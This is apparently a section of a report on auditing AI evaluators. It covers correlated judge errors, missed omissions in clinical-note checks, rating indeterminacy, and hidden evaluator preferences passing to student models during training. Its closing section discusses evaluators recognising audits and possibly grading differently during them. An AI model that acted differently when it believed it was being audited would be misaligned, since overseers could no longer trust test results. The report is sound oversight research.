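Suppose an evaluator and its auditor each give the wrong verdict on 10% of items, each item has two possible verdicts, and the models' errors have a correlation of 0.4. Both models are then wrong on 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09, or 4.6%, of items, so the auditor misses 46% of the evaluator's errors. The audit result also looks better than it would with an independent auditor, because the two models disagree on 10.8% of items instead of 18%.

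A correlation of 0.4 is realistic. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The pairs came from a test set called MNLI, and a hundred people had already labelled each pair. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the most common human label. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391.

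A formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of evaluators and *r* the average correlation between their errors. For nine evaluators with *r* = 0.391, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Adding more evaluators hardly helps, because at that correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

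Kohli repeated the test on three other datasets. SNLI has the same task with different sentences, AlphaNLI asks which of two explanations fits a story, and RewardBench asks which of two answers is better.

| Test set | Effective votes of nine | Majority verdict correct | Best single model correct | Predicted if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
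| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine models gave the same verdict on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the models' errors were independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. An auditor who checks only split verdicts would miss all of these errors.

Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, but this can't explain most of the result. If 51 people out of 100 choose one label and nine models choose another, the models have not clearly made a mistake. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes, and RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers, gave the lowest figure of all. Ambiguity probably does prevent any panel from reaching the 94% predicted for MNLI.

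Choosing models from different developers barely reduced the overlap. The average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different developers. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy gained almost nothing.

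People share fewer mistakes than AI evaluators do. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten humans would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the three sets with human labels. That estimate comes from drawing ten labels at random for each item, without tracking who gave them, so it leaves out any habits that particular people share.

The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may overlap even more. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even after a correction for the agreement that high accuracy produces by itself. Those models date from 2024 and earlier, so it is unclear whether the trend has continued.

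Goel and colleagues also found that evaluators gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Nine evaluators marked free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those by Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Llama was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% against 41%. The pattern held for all nine evaluators after an adjustment for accuracy. This is only a correlation, but it has an obvious mechanism, since an evaluator that makes a particular mistake will mark an answer containing the same mistake as correct.

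Before relying on an AI auditor, an organisation can give it and the evaluator a few hundred items with known answers and count how often both are wrong. Kohli advises caution when a panel's effective votes are less than half its size. People should still re-grade a random sample that includes items that all the models agree on.

### Content that is missing

Some mistakes are so common among AI evaluators that adding another evaluator would hardly help. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied one such mistake in medicine in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. AI "scribes" listen to consultations and draft notes for a doctor to sign, and a second model often checks each note against the transcript. In published human audits of these notes, missing information was the most common kind of error.

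To test whether evaluators notice omissions, the team listed the facts that each transcript established, repaired a reference note until it contained them, and then removed, added or altered a single fact. This produced 293 notes with an omission and 202 with an addition or alteration, each paired with its correct version. Removing every trace of a fact was surprisingly hard because clinical notes repeat information. Two AI models checked 126 attempts and rejected 44% of them.

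The team tested eight evaluator designs built on one OpenAI model. The designs differed in whether the prompt mentioned completeness, whether the verdict was a score or a yes-or-no answer, and whether the evaluator ran once or eight times. The team measured how often each design rated the flawed note below its correct version, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 50%. Across the eight designs, the rate was 79% to 94% for additions and alterations but only 50% to 63% for omissions.

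These evaluators would have done well in a repeat test, since they gave the same verdict on the same note 93.2% of the time. They would also have passed a planted-flaw test in which every flaw was a false statement. An auditor who plants flaws therefore needs to remove information from notes as well as insert false statements, and to report the two results separately.

Fox and colleagues suggest that omissions are hard for the evaluator to detect because there is no specific text to check. The evaluator can compare a false statement with the transcript, but it has no such starting point when asked "Is anything missing?" Rewording the prompt didn't solve the problem. When the team asked for a yes-or-no verdict on completeness as well as accuracy, the evaluator flagged more of the notes with omissions, but also nearly a third of the complete ones.

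It did help to have the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The team did this both as a series of separate steps and as a single long prompt.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs, scoring eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Yes-or-no verdict on accuracy and completeness | 40.3% | 31.8% |
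| Listing and checking facts in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Listing and checking facts in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Both methods still missed most omissions. They did worst when the correct note stated a fact twice and the team had deleted only one of the statements. The team chose the cut-offs after seeing the data, so the results may slightly overstate how well the methods work. The cut-offs also did not transfer to real notes from commercial scribes.

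In the eight designs, the models had no room to reason before answering, which the team chose to match the budgets of real deployments. The single prompt worked only once the model had space to write out its list, so evaluators with more room to reason may miss less than the headline figures suggest. A Google model also did better than the OpenAI one on single notes, flagging about 20% of those with omissions and under 4% of the complete ones. But the gap between omissions and other errors appeared in both companies' models, and an auditor should assume it exists until a test shows otherwise.

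### Items that cannot be blinded

A physician, also one of the authors, checked several parts of this study by answering 70 questions in 58 minutes. The team could hide the AI's verdict in only some of the questions, because the others made no sense without it. For example, one type showed a fact that the AI had extracted from a transcript and the quotation it had cited as support. The physician had to judge whether the quotation supported the fact, so the question revealed the verdict being audited.

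| Question | Verdict hidden? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does this quotation support the extracted fact? | No | Agreed with the AI on 10 of 10 |
| Was this a real defect, and did the repair fix it? | No | Agreed on 8 of 8 |
| Was it right to reject this test note? | No | Agreed on 6 of 6 |
| Is this a real omission? (The AI panel had said no) | Yes | Agreed on 8 of 10, could not tell on 2 |
| How serious is this fact? | Yes | Same grade on 14 of 20 |
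| Is this fact in the note? | Yes | Agreed with the fact-checking method on 10 of 10 |

Fox and colleagues call the results in the top three rows endorsements, meaning that a clinician looked and did not object, and keep them separate from the blinded measurements, a sensible distinction for any audit. They could have gone further with the quotations. A later AI check had accepted all ten facts, so the physician never saw one that the AI considered unsupported. Mixing in unmarked rejected facts would have made the physician's agreement much more informative, because the physician could no longer assume that a displayed fact had passed.

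Three days later, the same physician graded the seriousness of a targeted sample of 24 more facts. Ten of them had triggered an alarm because the AI considered them critical and missing from the note. Grading blind, the physician agreed that one of the ten was critical. The physician then looked at the AI's grades and reasons for the 15 facts on which the two had disagreed, and changed five grades. After those changes, the physician rated six of the ten as critical.

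The team says the blind pass missed some context, such as a cough that mattered because the patient also had signs of a blood clot in the leg. That is plausible, since the blind pass took less than eight minutes. But the AI's reasons may also have swayed the physician. Because the physician reopened only the disagreements, agreement could only rise or stay the same. The team reports both figures, with the blind one first.

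The physician's weighted kappa with the AI was 0.28 in the targeted sample and 0.63 in the earlier session. The two numbers are not comparable because the targeted sample contained far more facts that the AI had graded critical.

### Work with more than one defensible grade

When a doctor calls a fact "supporting" and an AI calls it "critical", neither is necessarily wrong. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a single grader would accept more than one rating. This is different from disagreement between two graders who each accept only one rating.

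Suppose a human grader and an AI evaluator are asked whether a comment is toxic, and it could be a joke between friends or an insult, depending on the context. Both think either answer is reasonable, but if they have to pick one, the human may lean towards "no" and the AI towards "yes". An audit would then record an error on every such comment, even though the two hold the same view.

Collecting more forced yes-or-no choices does not reveal whether graders disagree with each other or each find both answers acceptable. If half of a group of graders answer "yes" when asked whether a comment is toxic, half may be sure that it is and half sure that it isn't, or all of them may think both answers are fine and pick at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can distinguish these situations only if the options cover every combination of answers a grader might accept, for example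 by including "maybe" for comments where both "yes" and "no" are acceptable.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* recommends asking graders to mark every rating they consider reasonable, which can change which evaluator looks best. In a test of eight models on a set of online comments, Mistral Small agreed best with people when graders could mark several ratings, but came seventh when they had to pick one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first when graders had to pick one, but agreed with people's decisions 30% less well than Mistral Small when they could mark several. The paper's final version covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, and finds that audits that make graders pick one rating can select an evaluator that performs up to 31% worse.

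Allowing several answers means that a grader who marks everything as reasonable can never be wrong. An auditor can guard against this by including some items with only one defensible rating. The organisation still has to decide what to do with the ambiguous comments. A children's site might remove them all, while a political forum might leave them up.

A narrower rubric reduces disagreement but may do so by enforcing a bad rule. Suppose a rubric gives two marks out of ten for citing at least five sources, and a student lists five irrelevant books. The evaluator awards both marks every time, whatever the student's name or the layout of the essay. Human graders who follow the same rubric also award both marks, so kappa is perfect. The audits would not detect a fault, because none of them tests the rubric itself.

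In the medical study, a written rubric changed the standard that the AI models applied. Two models grading the seriousness of facts without a rubric agreed with a kappa of only 0.18. A different pair, grading different facts with a rubric, reached 0.66. The models also graded more severely with the rubric than without it. Greater agreement does not show that the new standard was right. In the first session, the physician gave the same grade to only three of the seven facts that the models had called critical.

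An auditor can test a rubric by asking a few experts to rank a small sample without it. The auditor can then discuss with them the items where their order differs most from the rubric's. Experts will disagree with each other more without a rubric than with one, so this method is better for finding bad rules than for measuring accuracy.

### Preferences nobody thought to test

A paired test can rule out a large effect of one feature, such as length or an author's name, but it cannot detect a preference for a feature that is not on the auditor's list. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) shows how obscure such a preference can be, and how it can spread to another model that learns from the evaluator's scores.

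Researchers gave an evaluator a preference for one animal, in some experiments with the instruction "You love elephants." For each prompt, a second model, the student, wrote eight lists of numbers or invented words, and the evaluator scored them. The rules kept the animals' names out of the lists. Training made the student more likely to write the lists that scored above average. The student never saw anything the evaluator wrote.

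An identical student trained with an evaluator that preferred another animal, such as tigers. After 80 rounds of training, Kim and Choi compared how likely each student was to name each animal as its favourite. They tried 48 combinations of student, evaluator, type of list and pair of animals, and excluded two because the student followed the rules too rarely. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student had shifted towards naming its own evaluator's animal by more than chance would explain. Six of those 17 used lists containing only numbers.

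The preference transferred through details that no person would notice. Evaluators gave slightly higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. Naming an animal in the instruction also made the evaluator slightly favour larger or smaller numbers. When the researchers removed only the difference between the two evaluators' scores, the transfer disappeared in both combinations they tested.

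An audit of the evaluator's average behaviour would miss this, because the animal accounted for only 0.4% to 4% of the evaluators' total effect on training. The two evaluators scored nearly everything alike. But each student received about 20,000 scores, and a faint preference can add up when it consistently shifts them in the same direction. Reading an evaluator's explanations would not reliably reveal the preference either, since written reasoning can leave out what influenced the verdict.

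Audits that test only for known biases would miss an unexpected one, such as a preference for the letters in "elephant". Auditors can use another model to suggest features to test, as in the *BiasScope* study, but they will find only features that the model proposes and that visibly change the verdicts. Each test that the evaluator passes removes suspicion of only one bias, and the number of possible biases is unlimited.

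Kim and Choi also tested traits that matter more for safety, using evaluators that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, students had moved towards the evaluator's trait in four of 12 combinations and away from it in two. They propose checking, before training, whether a trait shows up in the evaluator's scores and whether those scores would push the student towards it. This check correctly predicted which combinations would show no transfer. But somebody has to name the trait first, so the check, like a list of biases, misses any trait that nobody thought to include.

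The effects were small. In a typical successful case, the relative likelihood of the two animals' names differed between the students by about 6%. The animal a student actually named changed in only two combinations, and chance could explain both. For the safety-related traits, the choices implied by the students' probabilities shifted by at most one percentage point. The students were also tiny by current standards, with fewer than two billion parameters.

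The scores were also unusual because each was the probability that the evaluator itself would have written the list, which carries far more detail than a mark out of ten. Transfer still occurred in two combinations when the researchers kept only the order of the eight scores, so coarser verdicts may not prevent it. A preference this faint would hardly matter to an organisation that only marks essays, but it is a risk for developers who train models on an evaluator's verdicts.

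Using an evaluator from a different model family looks like a sensible precaution for those developers during training. Kim and Choi detected no transfer with such an evaluator, or with a larger model from either family. The larger and unrelated evaluators still had the preference, but it affected their scores for different lists, which did not push the student in the same direction. However, failing to detect an effect in small models is weak evidence that larger ones are safe.

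### Whether an evaluator recognises an audit

An evaluator that recognised an audit might grade differently during it. The evidence that AI models notice tests comes mainly from models being evaluated, rather than from models grading other work. In Finke and Casper's study, for example, the Claude models that suspected a test were responding to news stories. Their suspicion may not have changed their answers, and the same models might not become suspicious while grading.

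Evaluators can also recognise the material, as Claude Opus 5.5 did with published papers in Guo's study. But recognising a paper is different from realising that somebody is checking the grade, and neither finding shows whether evaluators behave better during audits.

Some audits in this report are easier for the evaluator to recognise than others. It cannot recognise an audit in which people re-grade its past work, because it returned its verdicts before anyone drew the sample. A repeated request in a new conversation also looks like any other request. Two identical essays side by side are much more conspicuous, as is an essay with one absurd sentence in the middle.

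Auditors can make such tests less obvious by using realistic flaws, mixing the test items into ordinary batches and leaving the prompt unchanged. They can also compare the results with the evaluator's ordinary work. If an evaluator catches 90% of planted errors, but people re-grading its past verdicts find that it caught only 50% of similar natural ones, the 50% figure is the better guide to how it will perform. The evaluator may have recognised the test, or the planted errors may have been easier to spot.
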